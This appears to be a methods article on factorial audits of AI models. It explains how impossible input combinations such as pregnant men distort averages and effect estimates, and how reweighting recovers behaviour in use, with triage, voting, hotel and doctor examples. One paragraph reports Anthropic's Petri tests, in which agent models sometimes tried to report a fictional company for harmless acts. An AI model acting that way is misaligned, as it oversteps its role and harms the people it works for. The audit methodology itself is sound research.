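# Auditing models with implausible or impossible input combinations: what the results show about behaviour in use

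## What a factorial audit tests and how impossible cases arise

A behavioural audit tests an AI model by sending it inputs and drawing conclusions from its outputs, without examining its code or internal workings. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call this level of access black-box access and argue that auditors need at least this much. It is convenient mainly because the auditor chooses the inputs. Before a hospital starts using a triage model, which sorts patients by urgency, it can test the model on kinds of patient it has never admitted.

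In a factorial audit, the auditor picks a few attributes, such as age and sex, chooses a short list of values for each, and tests the model on every combination. The full set of combinations is the factorial grid, and each combination is a cell. The number of cells is the product of the lengths of the lists. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) describes a small grid in which two ages, two genders and two nationalities make eight identities. The auditors place each identity in front of otherwise identical prompts. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, built a much larger grid at the AI company Anthropic. They crossed nine ages (20 to 100), three genders and five racial categories with 70 yes-or-no decisions on matters such as loans, visas and job offers, which gave 9 × 3 × 5 × 70 = 9,450 questions for the company's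 model Claude 2.0.

Social scientists were using this design before language models existed, in factorial surveys where people judge short fictional descriptions called vignettes. *Complexity, Learning Effects and Plausibility of Vignettes in the Factorial Survey Design* (Auspurg, Hinz and Liebig, 2009) explains that the design isolates the effects of single factors that tend to occur together in real life, but can also produce vignettes that describe rare or even impossible situations. Researchers can limit the number of these by asking people to rate only a well-chosen sample of the vignettes. A model doesn't get tired, so it can rate them all. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), which compares such surveys on humans and language models, gives the model every combination of attribute values, including the odd ones.

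### Why auditors cross attributes

Attributes are often correlated in real records. Older applicants tend to have longer careers, and pregnant patients are nearly all women between their teens and their forties. If a triage model marks pregnant patients as urgent more often than others, an auditor may not be able to tell from the records alone whether it responds to pregnancy, sex or age.

*LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) audited language models for bias against people who hold several marginalised identities at once. In a natural sample, the paper points out, correlated attributes make it impossible to separate the effect of a pair of attributes from the effects of each one, and some groups are too small to study. The researchers therefore generated 10,000 fictional Indian personas and drew gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class and religion independently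 of one another. The exception was caste, which they paired only with religions in which it occurs, since full independence would have produced some personas whose caste and religion do not go together.

Impossible cases arise when the value of one attribute limits the values another can take, so crossing attributes does not always produce them. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) combine 12 base profiles with 40 names each, which makes 480 test cases in each of three domains (hiring, lending and medical triage). The profiles contain no demographic details, so any name can go with any profile.

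### A triage model and its twelve test patients

Suppose a hospital has a triage model that takes a patient's sex, pregnancy status and age and returns the probability that it will mark the patient as urgent. An auditor tests it on every combination of two sexes, two pregnancy values and three ages (8, 30 and 75), which gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 cells. The last two columns of the table show invented numbers for the share of the hospital's patients in each cell and the model's output for that cell.

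| Cell | Sex | Pregnant | Age | Share of patients in use, p(x) | Probability of "urgent", f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Female | No | 8 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| 2 | Female | No | 30 | 0.20 | 0.1 |
| 3 | Female | No | 75 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| 4 | Female | Yes | 8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 5 | Female | Yes | 30 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| 6 | Female | Yes | 75 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 7 | Male | No | 8 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| 8 | Male | No | 30 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
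| 9 | Male | No | 75 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| 10 | Male | Yes | 8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 11 | Male | Yes | 30 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 12 | Male | Yes | 75 | 0 | 0.9 |

Five cells (4, 6, 10, 11 and 12) pair pregnancy with a male patient or with an age of 8 or 75, and the example treats all five as impossible. A clinician could dispute this, because very early puberty makes pregnancy at eight remotely possible, and a hospital may record a pregnant transgender man's sex as male.

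The five cells are there because the grid is balanced. Six cells describe pregnant patients and six describe patients who are not pregnant, and each half contains three women, three men and two patients of each age. A difference in average output between the halves therefore cannot come from a different mix of ages or sexes. This balance requires a pregnant man for every pregnant woman, and a pregnant 75-year-old for every pregnant 30-year-old. If the auditor deletes the five cells, the grid is no longer balanced, and the only pregnant patient left is a woman of 30, as in the hospital's own records. The only clean comparison left for pregnancy is cell 5 against cell 2. That comparison is also the most useful one for the hospital, since all its pregnant patients fall in the one remaining pregnant cell.

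With more attributes, the share of impossible combinations can become very large. *Disclosure risk assessment with Bayesian non-parametric hierarchical modelling* (Battiston and Rimella, 2024) uses ten variables from the 2000 US census for New York State, including age, sex, marital status, education and veteran status. Crossing them gives 2,566,080 cells. Sixty rules, each barring some combination of values, eliminate 2,317,030 of these cells, or about 90%. If an auditor gave every cell equal weight, about nine in ten questions would therefore describe people who cannot exist.

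### Impossible, surprising and rare

Statisticians call a combination with probability zero a structural zero, and one that could occur but is missing from the data a sampling zero. Lodato, Iyer and To (2025), in *Bounding interventional queries from generalized incomplete contingency tables*, attribute structural zeros to logical or physical constraints, and sampling zeros to small samples or rare events. For audits, it helps to divide unusual combinations a little more finely.

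Some combinations are logically impossible. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, give examples made by combining fields from different real records, such as a person who graduated from high school before being born, or a resident of Idaho whose county is Los Angeles. A record with no children and a male first child is also impossible. *Multiple Imputation and Synthetic Data Generation with the R package NPBayesImputeCat* (2020), a guide to software for survey data, gives another example, a son older than his biological father.

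Others are physically impossible. Systolic blood pressure is the pressure when the heart contracts and diastolic the pressure between beats, so the first cannot be below the second. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021), in *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*, class that case as physically impossible and a birth date after a graduation date as logically impossible. The pregnant men in the triage grid are also physically impossible, as is a woman with prostate cancer, which *Enabling Scalable Evaluation of Bias Patterns in Medical LLMs* (2024) classes as biologically infeasible. The line between logical and physical impossibility is not always sharp. The 2023 paper by Mase and his co-authors lists, among its medical examples, a patient whose minimum blood oxygen is above the average, which is impossible by arithmetic alone. The distinction matters little, because no real person fits either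 kind of case.

A socially surprising case breaks expectations about how lives go but violates no law of nature. Tamkin's team tried to exclude such cases by dropping question templates that mentioned children or students, which could have produced "a 90-year-old child". Some remained. One of the 70 decisions is whether to approve an enlistment, and because the grid crosses every decision with every age, it includes a 100-year-old recruit. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) adapted the same material but varied only gender and race, combining 65 scenarios with two genders and four racial categories to make 520 prompts. This design avoids pairing ages with decisions they do not fit, but it cannot measure the effect of age, the one attribute on which Tamkin's team had found Claude 2.0 less favourable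 to a protected group, people over 60.

The last group consists of cases that are rare but possible. Mase and his colleagues mention a district with many large residential lots and a high crime rate. Another example is breast cancer in a man, which is rare, but a medical model still needs to be right for the men who have it. Rare combinations can even be the ones of greatest interest. Lodato and colleagues give the example of aggressive treatments in elderly patients, where doctors most want data but have little.

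The four kinds call for different handling, and at least one recent benchmark rejects cases in line with this division. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a language model to reject test items only if they are logically or physically impossible, whether because of biology, contradictory gender and kinship roles, or contradictory age and role. Items that describe a surprising or rare person are accepted.

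Structural zeros are harder to tell from sampling zeros in a particular dataset than these examples suggest. The New York data cover 953,076 people, and nobody under 18 is in either of the two highest of the eleven education levels. For eight-year-olds this is clearly a structural zero, but a seventeen-year-old could conceivably have a degree, and the empty cell looks the same in both cases. Mase and colleagues concede that although methods exist for judging whether an input is unlike the data, none reliably identifies which inputs are possible.

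### Behaviour in use

Explaining what an impossible case contributes to an audit requires distinguishing two distributions. The deployment distribution, p(x), is how often each input x occurs when the model is in use. The audit distribution, q(x), is how often it occurs in the audit. If an auditor tests every cell of the triage grid once, q(x) is 1/12 for each cell. The support of p(x) is the set of inputs for which p(x) is above zero, which here is the seven possible cells.

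These are distributions over inputs, which can differ from the people they describe. If a clerk ticks the wrong box, the model may receive a record of a pregnant man of 75. Where forms let such errors through, an input describing an impossible person has a small but positive p(x). From here on, "impossible case" means an input that logic, physics or the rules of the record exclude, and which the auditor therefore treats as outside the support. An "implausible case" is one that could occur but is rare or surprising.

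Write f(x) for the model's response to input x. Its average behaviour in use is then

Σ p(x) f(x),

that is, the response in each cell multiplied by the share of real inputs in that cell, added up over all cells. With the numbers in the table:

0.10 × 0.2 + 0.20 × 0.1 + 0.20 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.10 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.1 + 0.20 × 0.4 = 0.265

The model marks 26.5% of the hospital's patients as urgent. The plain average over the grid, Σ q(x) f(x), is 54%, about twice as high, mostly because the five impossible cells hold five twelfths of the weight and each has an output of 0.9. If the model returned 0 for those five cells instead, the grid average would fall to 17%. No patient's output would change, so the average in use would stay at 26.5%.

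A cell with p(x) = 0 adds nothing to the sum, whatever the model does there. The model's response in that cell can be indirect evidence about behaviour in use, but only if it helps predict the response in a cell that real patients occupy. Showing that it does requires an argument about how the model works, which the audit result alone does not provide.

### Three things an auditor may want to know

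Whether indirect evidence is useful depends on the purpose of the audit. Cen and Alur list reasons for auditing that range from legal compliance to discovering vulnerabilities. For dealing with impossible cases, it is enough to distinguish three broad purposes: estimating how often something happens in use, learning which inputs the model relies on, and finding failures.

Estimating frequency is the most demanding of these aims, since it needs p(x) or a good substitute. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI does it. OpenAI takes a representative sample of past conversations, has the unreleased model write the next reply, and counts the misbehaviour. The researchers compared these forecasts with forecasts from a set of "challenging prompts", which also came from real users but were selected by OpenAI because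 they had made earlier models misbehave. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the representative sample gave the right direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, and the challenging prompts in 7 of 13. Thirteen cases are not many, but all of those challenging prompts lay inside the support, so a skewed q(x) seems able to spoil a forecast even without impossible inputs. An impossible case is no use for estimating frequency, because its correct weight is zero.

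Strange cases are more useful to an auditor who wants to know which inputs a model relies on. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one AI system tests another through simulated conversations. In some of the tests the model worked as an agent inside a fictional company and came across evidence of wrongdoing. Models sometimes tried to report the company even when the "wrongdoing" was explicitly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that the models may follow the pattern of a familiar story more than a concern to prevent harm. A realistic crime could not have separated these two explanations, so it doesn't matter that hardly any real deployment will contain the harmless version. The pregnant man of 30 in the triage grid might be useful in the same way. If the model rates him as far more urgent than other men of his age, it evidently uses the pregnancy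 field even when the sex field is "male". It is less certain that the model combines the fields in the same way for real patients, because here it has had to extrapolate, that is, to answer for an input unlike any in its training data.

In a search for failures, a single case can be enough. Anthropic says of Petri that an individual instance of worrying behaviour deserves investigation whatever the average scores are. Rare and surprising inputs are good places to look, and an auditor can also try extreme situations that have not yet come up. Impossible inputs are harder to use, because an output counts as a failure only against some standard. If the triage software crashes on a pregnant man of 75, that fault is worth fixing, since a typing error could produce such a record. If it returns 0.9, it is hard to say what it got wrong, because no doctor can name the correct urgency for a patient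 who cannot exist. At most, one could expect the model to flag the record as questionable.

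## How impossible cases enter an average effect

Besides the average response over a grid, auditors usually want an effect, meaning how far the response moves when one attribute changes and the others stay fixed. The standard measure is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE, which is the average change in the response when one attribute changes, taken over a stated distribution of the other attributes. It comes from conjoint experiments, in which researchers show people profiles (of political candidates, for example) with randomly drawn attributes and ask them to rate the profiles or choose between them.

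An average effect depends on how much weight each combination of the other attributes gets. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2019) give an example in their conference slides, *Experimental Design and Statistical Inference for Conjoint Analysis*. The effect on voters of a candidate being a woman rather than a man may differ between candidates who are pro-choice Democrats, pro-life Democrats, pro-choice Republicans and pro-life Republicans. An experiment that picks party and abortion position by coin toss gives each of the four effects a weight of 0.25. In the slides' example of a realistic population, the weights are 0.45, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.53. The two averages can therefore differ, even though the voters and their opinions are the same.

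### The gap formula

Let z stand for one setting of all the other attributes, and let t(z) be the effect of the attribute of interest at that setting, that is, the model's output with the new value minus its output with the old one. Let q(z) be the weight of setting z in the audit and p(z) its weight in use. Then:

Effect in the audit = Σ q(z) t(z)

Effect in use = Σ p(z) t(z)

Gap = Σ [q(z) − p(z)] t(z)

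An effect in use exists only at settings z where both values of the attribute can occur, because otherwise half of the comparison is missing. Each weight p(z) is therefore how often that setting occurs, rescaled so that the weights add up to one.

Suppose first that the effect t(z) is the same number c at every setting, which means that there are no interactions (one attribute's effect does not depend on the value of another). Both sets of weights add up to one, so the gap is c × (1 − 1) = 0, and the audit gives the right effect even if most of its cells are impossible.

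Interactions can produce a gap, but they don't always. For example, if the effect of sex depends only on age, and the audit has the same mix of ages as the hospital, the gap is still zero, whatever the audit does with the other attributes. When there is a gap, it cannot be larger than the difference between the highest and lowest t(z), multiplied by the share of the weight that would have to move to turn q into p.

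### Sex and pregnancy

This example uses a simpler triage model than the one in the previous section, with only two inputs, sex and pregnancy. The table gives made-up rates at which the model marks patients as urgent.

| | Woman | Man | Effect of being a woman, t(z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not pregnant | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Pregnant | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

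An auditor who tests all four cells and weights them equally finds that the model marks women as urgent 20 percentage points more often than men. But a man and a woman who differ only in sex can both exist only if neither is pregnant, and in that case the difference is zero. All 20 points come from comparing a pregnant woman with a "pregnant man". In the formula, q gives each row half the weight, while p gives the first row all of it. Since q misplaces half the weight and t(z) varies by 0.40, this example reaches the ceiling of 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20.

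Changing the output for the pregnant man from 0.30 to 0.70 removes the distortion without changing any real patient's result. The model now adds 30 points for pregnancy whatever the patient's sex, so the effect of sex is zero in both rows, even though the impossible cell still makes up a quarter of the grid.

The cell for pregnant men also distorts the estimated effect of pregnancy. With the original numbers, pregnancy raises the rate by 30 points for women and lowers it by 10 for men. The average effect is therefore 10 points, which understates the 30-point effect for the only people who can be pregnant.

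The direction of the error is also unpredictable. In the twelve-cell grid of the previous section, the average output is 5 points higher for men than for women. That difference comes entirely from the two pregnant 30-year-olds, for whom the model returned 0.9 for the man and 0.6 for the woman. The model could have returned almost any value for the impossible patient, and the estimated sex gap would have changed accordingly.

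Weighting the two rows by how common pregnancy is, without the condition on p(z), brings the effect much closer to zero but does not remove the impossible case. If 5% of patients are pregnant, the effect is 0.05 × 0.40, or 2 points, all of which comes from a patient who cannot exist.

Men and women can get different results even when the AMCE of sex is zero. If one in ten women at the hospital is pregnant, the model marks 43% of women and 40% of men as urgent. The hospital may well care about this 3-point difference, but it comes from the model's response to pregnancy, which the AMCE of sex is meant to leave out.

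In a table this small, the auditor can spot the problem by looking at t(z) row by row before averaging. With ten attributes there may be thousands of rows, and most audits report only the average. It then helps to split the gap in two. Let m be the share of the audit's weight on settings where one half of the comparison is impossible. Let T₁ be the average effect at those settings, T₂ the audit's average effect at the remaining ones, and T₃ the effect in use. The gap is then

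m(T₁ − T₂) + (T₂ − T₃).

Deleting the impossible comparisons removes the first term. The second remains, because the audit may still give the possible settings the wrong weights.

### Unlikely candidates in a voting experiment

Political scientists have measured how large the second term can be. In the main study, *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai first reviewed 59 applied articles to check common practice. They found that 88% drew attribute values uniformly, so that every profile was equally likely. (The earlier slides put the figure at more than 90%.) Fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason in the main text for the distribution they used. The 88% is partly an inference, because many articles did not state their probabilities. In unclear cases, de la Cuesta and colleagues counted an attribute as uniform if the standard errors for its values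 were indistinguishable.

Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, who defined the AMCE in 2014, suggested the uniform distribution as a default unless researchers had a strong substantive reason to prefer another. They also wrote that the choice matters and that researchers should justify it.

As an alternative, de la Cuesta and colleagues propose the population AMCE, which weights profiles by how often they occur in a target population. In their formula, the difference between the population and uniform versions depends, like the gap above, on an interaction and a difference between distributions.

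In an experiment by Ono and Burden, 1,583 people each chose between ten pairs of fictional candidates for president or Congress. The values of the candidates' 13 attributes were drawn uniformly and independently, so two thirds of the fictional Republicans were pro-choice or neutral on abortion. A later reanalysis compared them with 296 real Republican legislators, of whom one was pro-choice and two were neutral. Pro-choice Republicans are implausible but not impossible, so this experiment shows how much unlikely profiles can matter on their own.

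The researchers used the 115th US Congress (2017–2019) as the target population. They rebuilt the joint distribution of 12 attributes from biographies, votes and the scorecards of advocacy groups. They kept the uniform distribution for the last attribute, character, because they considered it too subjective. The table shows the effect of being a woman on the chance of being chosen, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

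| Office sought | Uniform profiles | Profiles like Republican legislators | Profiles like Democratic legislators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | −0.09 (−1.71 to 1.48) | −1.98 (−3.54 to −0.42) | +5.69 (4.13 to 7.25) |
| Both offices together | −1.25 (−2.36 to −0.19) | −2.20 (−3.30 to −1.10) | +2.64 (1.53 to 3.74) |

The original study found almost no effect of gender in races for Congress. With realistic profiles, women do slightly worse than men as Republicans and clearly better as Democrats, a difference that the near-zero average had masked. For presidential candidates, the estimate from uniformly distributed profiles was −2.42. Realistic profiles barely changed it, although they were just as far from uniform as those for Congress. Gender hardly interacted with the other attributes in presidential races, so the weights made little difference, as the formula implies.

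These confidence intervals understate the uncertainty in the estimates. To get the realistic estimates, the team fitted a statistical model to the original answers, treated it as the truth, and simulated an experiment with a better design. When they instead adjusted the original data directly, the estimates were similar but the intervals were much wider. For both offices together, the Republican estimate was −2.87 (−6.39 to 0.63) and the Democratic one 2.84 (−0.20 to 5.87), so both intervals include zero. The uniform experiment had collected too few answers about realistic candidates to show whether either effect differs from zero.

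For Democratic congressional candidates, party accounted for less than a fifth of the gap. The candidates' position on military spending contributed about 1.6 points, even though the effect of gender differed only modestly between the two positions, because the real distribution was far from an even split. The rest came from many small contributions, most of them imprecisely estimated. An auditor who corrects only the one or two attributes that look most suspicious may therefore miss most of the error. De la Cuesta and colleagues point out that excluding the oddest profiles, such as doctors without a college degree, is not enough either.

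An attribute's average effect also depends on how much other information a profile contains. In a second experiment, by Peterson, people saw a candidate's party together with a varying number of other attributes. In the reanalysis, sharing a voter's party raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by an estimated 62 percentage points or so when each other attribute appeared 20% of the time, and by about 38 points when each appeared 80% of the time. An attribute's effect on a language model could similarly differ between an audit prompt with three facts about an applicant and a real application with fifty.

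### How often attributes interact in language models

Auditors could worry much less about odd combinations if attributes seldom interacted in language models. The largest recent test of this is the November 2026 audit of Indian personas by Rahul and colleagues. Thirteen open models read short scenes describing the personas and rated each one on 82 questionnaire items. The researchers combined the answers into nine scores, covering personality traits, curiosity about thinking, empathy, anxiety and depression. They then tested 738 pairs of attribute values, such as "woman" with "Muslim", for interactions.

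Many earlier audits report an intersectional effect when people with both attributes fare worse, or score further from the average, than people with either one. But two attributes can meet this criterion without interacting. Suppose a model rates women 3 points above a baseline on anxiety and Muslims 4 points above it on depression. If the effects add up, a Muslim woman is 3 points above the baseline on one scale and 4 on the other. By Pythagoras, that puts her 5 points from the baseline, further than either attribute alone would.

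Rahul and colleagues fitted an additive baseline, in which each attribute value shifts the scores by a fixed amount, and looked for pairs whose scores departed from the sum. This method flagged an average of 22 pairs per model (3.0%), compared with 52 (7.1%) under the usual criterion. Only about nine pairs per model appeared on both lists. On synthetic data with no interactions, the usual criterion produced 66 false alarms per dataset and the additive method produced 0.09, so the lower figure is more credible.

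Even so, 3.0% is not an estimate of how many interactions exist. When the researchers used the individual questionnaire items instead of the nine scores, the share rose to 7.5%. The method can also miss weak interactions, and de la Cuesta's voting example shows that many weak ones can add up to a large gap. Some pairs were too rare to test, including 47 combinations of caste and social class. In a separate experiment, the researchers changed only the caste (from Brahmin to Dalit) and class (from rich to poor working class) of individual personas. In 12 of the 13 models, these two changes interacted clearly more strongly than a reference pair of small changes in age and class.

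The researchers limited which castes could be paired with which religions, excluding personas such as a Brahmin Muslim. They kept other contradictions, such as a man described as lesbian, so that they could estimate every combination. They warn that a flag on such a pair may reflect the model's response to the contradiction.

That reaction can also affect the results for pairs that do occur. In the triage table, an additive baseline fitted to all four cells is off by 10 points in every cell, including the three that describe real patients. Without the pregnant man, an additive baseline fits the other three perfectly. In the persona audit, pairs of gender identity and sexual orientation, which include the contradictory personas, made up under 2% of the tests but a third of the flags. The three strongest pairs all describe possible people, such as a transgender person who is queer, and two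 of these pairs appeared in all 13 models. A follow-up that changed only the two labels confirmed the interaction for queer transgender personas. Contradictions therefore seem unlikely to explain the main finding, though they may have affected its size.

### From traits to decisions

All of this concerns traits that models attribute to people. Decisions could behave quite differently, partly because a decision usually involves a threshold. Rahul and colleagues illustrate this with rounding. Suppose a persona's underlying score is 2.2, each of two attributes adds 0.2, and scores above 2.5 round up to 3. Either attribute alone gives 2.4, which rounds to 2, but both together give 2.6, which rounds to 3. The two attributes therefore interact in the rounded answer, even though their effects on the underlying score are exactly additive.

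A yes-or-no decision is a cruder form of rounding, with only two possible answers. If a model approves loans that score above 2.5, neither attribute alone changes the decision, but both together turn a refusal into an approval. The effect is not always large. In the researchers' synthetic data, rounding to four or five answer categories created detectable interactions in only about 3 of the 738 pairs. The size of the effect depends on how many cases lie close to the threshold, which an auditor cannot learn from trait ratings.

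The persona audit varied only identity, whereas a lender also considers financial facts such as income and debt. The significance of a debt depends on the borrower's income, so a competent model would very likely consider the two together. Finding few interactions between identity labels is therefore weak evidence about whether, for example, age and income interact in a loan decision.

### Hotels and doctors

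Two audits estimated AMCEs for decisions directly. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026), twelve models each chose one of five fictional hotels in 3,024 main trials. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (Gillani and Baig, 2026) used the same design with seven models and family doctors whose names signalled their gender and ethnicity.

Some of the main results, in percentage points:

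| Change | Effect on the chance of being recommended |
|---|---|
| Hotel rating from 3.9 to 4.7 | +31.6 |
| Hotel price from $129 to $249 a night | −30.0 |
| Hotel gains an eco-certificate | +11.6 |
| Doctor's rating from 3.9 to 4.7 | +31.4 |
| Doctor's fee from $90 to $190 a visit | −20.0 |
| Doctor has a female rather than a male name | +2.5 |

Both audits drew every attribute independently and with equal probabilities, except that no two options in a trial could have identical profiles and no two doctors could share a surname. None of the profiles is impossible, but some are odd. About one hotel in six has 2,100 reviews, the latest eleven months old. A hotel that collected so many reviews and then none for almost a year has probably closed. Excellent cheap hotels and poor expensive ones are also as common as any other combination, which is unlikely to be true of a real city.

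According to the formula, whether realistic profiles would change the results depends on interactions. Both audits found some, and in each, a high rating helped more when many reviews supported it. A third of the fictional hotels have 2,100 reviews, so in a town where most hotels have a few dozen, the average effect of a high rating would probably be smaller than 31.6 points.

The effects also depended on the type of customer. A third of the prompts in the doctor audit came from an uninsured patient paying out of pocket, and the fee mattered far more there than in the other prompts. When Gillani and Baig removed the description of the patient, the penalty for a high fee fell by about half. The 20-point figure therefore applies to a population in which one patient in three is uninsured. In the hotel audit, an eco-certificate was worth the same as a $65 cut in the nightly price for a couple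 who cared about sustainability, and a $37 cut for a family on a budget.

The effect of a doctor's name is harder to judge. Gender and ethnicity did not interact significantly after correction for multiple tests, so the 2.5-point effect of a female name may not depend much on the mix of ethnicities. But none of the thirteen planned hypotheses concerned an interaction between a name and a rating or fee. There is some reason to expect one, because when a model chooses one of five doctors, the setting z includes the other four. With uniform draws, a doctor rated 3.9 competes with at least one doctor rated 4.7 in about four out of five trials, and the name can then hardly matter. Real search results may offer several doctors with nearly equal ratings, where a small preference for certain names could decide more of the choices.

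Pooling the models adds another set of weights. The effect of an eco-certificate ranged from 0.2 to 29.9 points across the twelve models, and the pooled effect of 11.6 points weights each model equally, regardless of how many travellers use that model.

Both audits include a plausibility check. Baig and colleagues excluded trials in which one hotel dominated another, and the effects of rating and price moved by about 2.4 points. In the doctor audit, a similar filter moved the main effects by at most a few points and reversed none of them. These small shifts are reassuring about the large effects, but less so about an effect of 2.5 points. The filter is also a weak test of realism, because a hotel can plausibly be worse than its neighbour in every respect, and the hotel with 2,100 old reviews can still pass. The remaining trials still come from uniform draws.

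Baig and colleagues acknowledge that real listings have correlated attributes, but argue that the causal weights are still identified. That is correct for the uniform mix of hotels they tested. Because they also found interactions, the weights may differ for the hotels in an actual city. They could estimate the difference from the answers they already have by using a sample of real listings to give each trial an importance weight.

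## Reweighting audit results to the cases met in use

Once an auditor has a model's responses to every cell of a grid, they can average them with different weights without querying the model again. This reweighting is justified by work on covariate shift, in which two input distributions differ but the relation from input to output stays the same. The term goes back to Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), which gives sample surveys and designed experiments as settings where the observed inputs are distributed differently from the population. A factorial audit is a designed experiment in this sense.

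Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, proved that reweighting gives an almost unbiased estimate of a model's error in the new setting, whatever the model and the measure of error. The proof assumes that the relation between inputs and outputs doesn't change. When the audit measures error, this is an assumption about the world, for instance that patients with identical records are equally ill in two hospitals. When it measures only the model's behaviour, the relation is the model itself, which stays fixed if the hospital runs the audited version with the same settings and the input x includes everything the model receives.

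### How the weights work

The importance weight of a cell is w(x) = p(x)/q(x), its share in use divided by its share in the audit. Multiplying each response by its weight and averaging over the audit gives

Σ q(x) w(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) [p(x)/q(x)] f(x) = Σ p(x) f(x).

The left side is the audit mean of w(x)f(x), and the right side is the model's average behaviour in use. The middle step works only where q(x) is above zero, because otherwise the ratio is undefined. Owen (2018) states the condition in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo* as q(x) > 0 wherever f(x)p(x) is not zero. Since an auditor does not know f(x) in advance, to be safe the grid must cover every x where p(x) is above zero.

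Suppose another hospital with a different mix of patients wants to use the triage model from the twelve-cell example. Each cell makes up 1/12 of the audit, so its weight is 12 times its share of that hospital's patients.

| Cell | Share at the new hospital, p(x) | Weight, w(x) | Probability of "urgent", f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girl, 8 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.2 |
| Boy, 8 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.2 |
| Woman, 30, not pregnant | 0.25 | 3.00 | 0.1 |
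| Woman, 30, pregnant | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| Man, 30 | 0.26 | 3.12 | 0.1 |
| Woman, 75 | 0.16 | 1.92 | 0.4 |
| Man, 75 | 0.14 | 1.68 | 0.4 |
| Each of the five impossible cells | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

The reweighted average is 22.1%, compared with 26.5% at the original hospital and 54% for the plain grid. If the auditor only deletes the five impossible cells and averages the other seven equally, the result is 28.6%, which is still too high because one of those seven describes a pregnant patient.

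Reweighting can also change how a language model compares with people. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) measured how differently owners and renters respond in an experiment on affordable housing. With equal weights, the difference was −0.285 among people and −0.242 for Qwen, the closest language model, a gap of 0.044. With weights matching the observed composition of the human benchmark, the difference changed little among people (−0.298) but shrank to −0.185 for Qwen, and the gap grew to 0.114. The researchers introduced these weights after the fact and treat the result as a robustness check.

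### Impossible cells and missing cells

An impossible cell has a weight of zero, so including it in the grid adds queries but doesn't affect the reweighted result. If the grid leaves out an input that occurs in use (p(x) > 0 but q(x) = 0), reweighting can't correct for the omission, because the auditor has no response to weight.

For example, an auditor might leave out pregnant women because they are only 3% of patients. The other six cells contribute 20.3 percentage points to the average. The missing patients could add anything from 0 to 3 points, so the true figure lies between 20.3% and 23.3%. Rescaling the six weights to add up to one gives 20.9%, but this assumes that the model treats pregnant women like the average of everyone else, and it actually marks 60% of them as urgent. The omission has a fairly small effect on the overall average because the group is small, but it leaves the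 audit with no information about how the model treats pregnant women.

Grids with numerical attributes nearly always have such gaps. The triage grid contains nobody aged 50, so the shares in the table make sense only if "30" stands for a whole band of adults. The auditor then assumes that the model treats a 50-year-old like a 30-year-old, and reweighting can't test that assumption or correct the estimate if it is wrong. A grid that is somewhat too large is therefore safer for estimating averages than one that is somewhat too small.

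Owen describes a defensive mixture, which guards against gaps in the grid. If the auditor takes half the queries from the grid and draws the other half from p(x), every kind of real input has a chance of appearing, and no weight can exceed 2.

### What 1,200 queries are worth

Suppose that each query returns only a label, "urgent" or "not urgent", which varies from run to run with the probability in the table. The auditor sends 100 queries per cell, 1,200 in all. Unequal weights make the average less precise, and the usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

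(Σ w)² / Σ w² = 1,200² / 2,721.6 ≈ 529

The sums run over all 1,200 queries. Owen derives the formula by assuming that every response has the same noise variance. Under this assumption, the weighted average is as precise as a plain average of 529 responses. The impossible cells account for 500 of the 671-query difference, and the unequal weights of the other seven cells account for the remaining 171.

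*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) criticises the formula for using only the weights, because the same weights can work well for estimating one quantity and very badly for another. In the triage example, the formula somewhat underestimates the effective sample size because the largest weights fall on non-pregnant 30-year-olds, whose labels vary little as the model rarely marks them as urgent. The actual standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, the same as the auditor would get by querying the model once for each of about 690 randomly chosen patients.

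If the model is deterministic, so that the same input always produces the same output, the figure of 529 is meaningless. For example, if the software outputs the probability itself, the last 99 queries in each cell only repeat the first, and seven queries, one for each possible cell, would give exactly 22.1%. Elvira and colleagues point out that the formula does not account for such repetition, because it does not use the samples themselves.

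The result still depends on the shares. If the hospital estimated them from a random sample of 200 patient records, the sampling error alone would give the average a standard error of about 1 percentage point, and further queries to the model would not reduce it.

### When a few responses carry most of the weight

The largest weight in the triage example is 3.12, which is mild. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that the number of samples needed is roughly exp(D), where D = Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/q(x)] is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution in use, p, is from the audit distribution, q. For the triage grid, exp(D) is about 2. For ten independent yes-or-no attributes, each split evenly in the audit but 95 to 5 in use, it is about 140, and for thirty it is about 2.8 million. Correlations among the attributes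 would raise it further. The rule gives an order of magnitude for responses in general, and fewer samples would be needed for a model that ignores most of the attributes.

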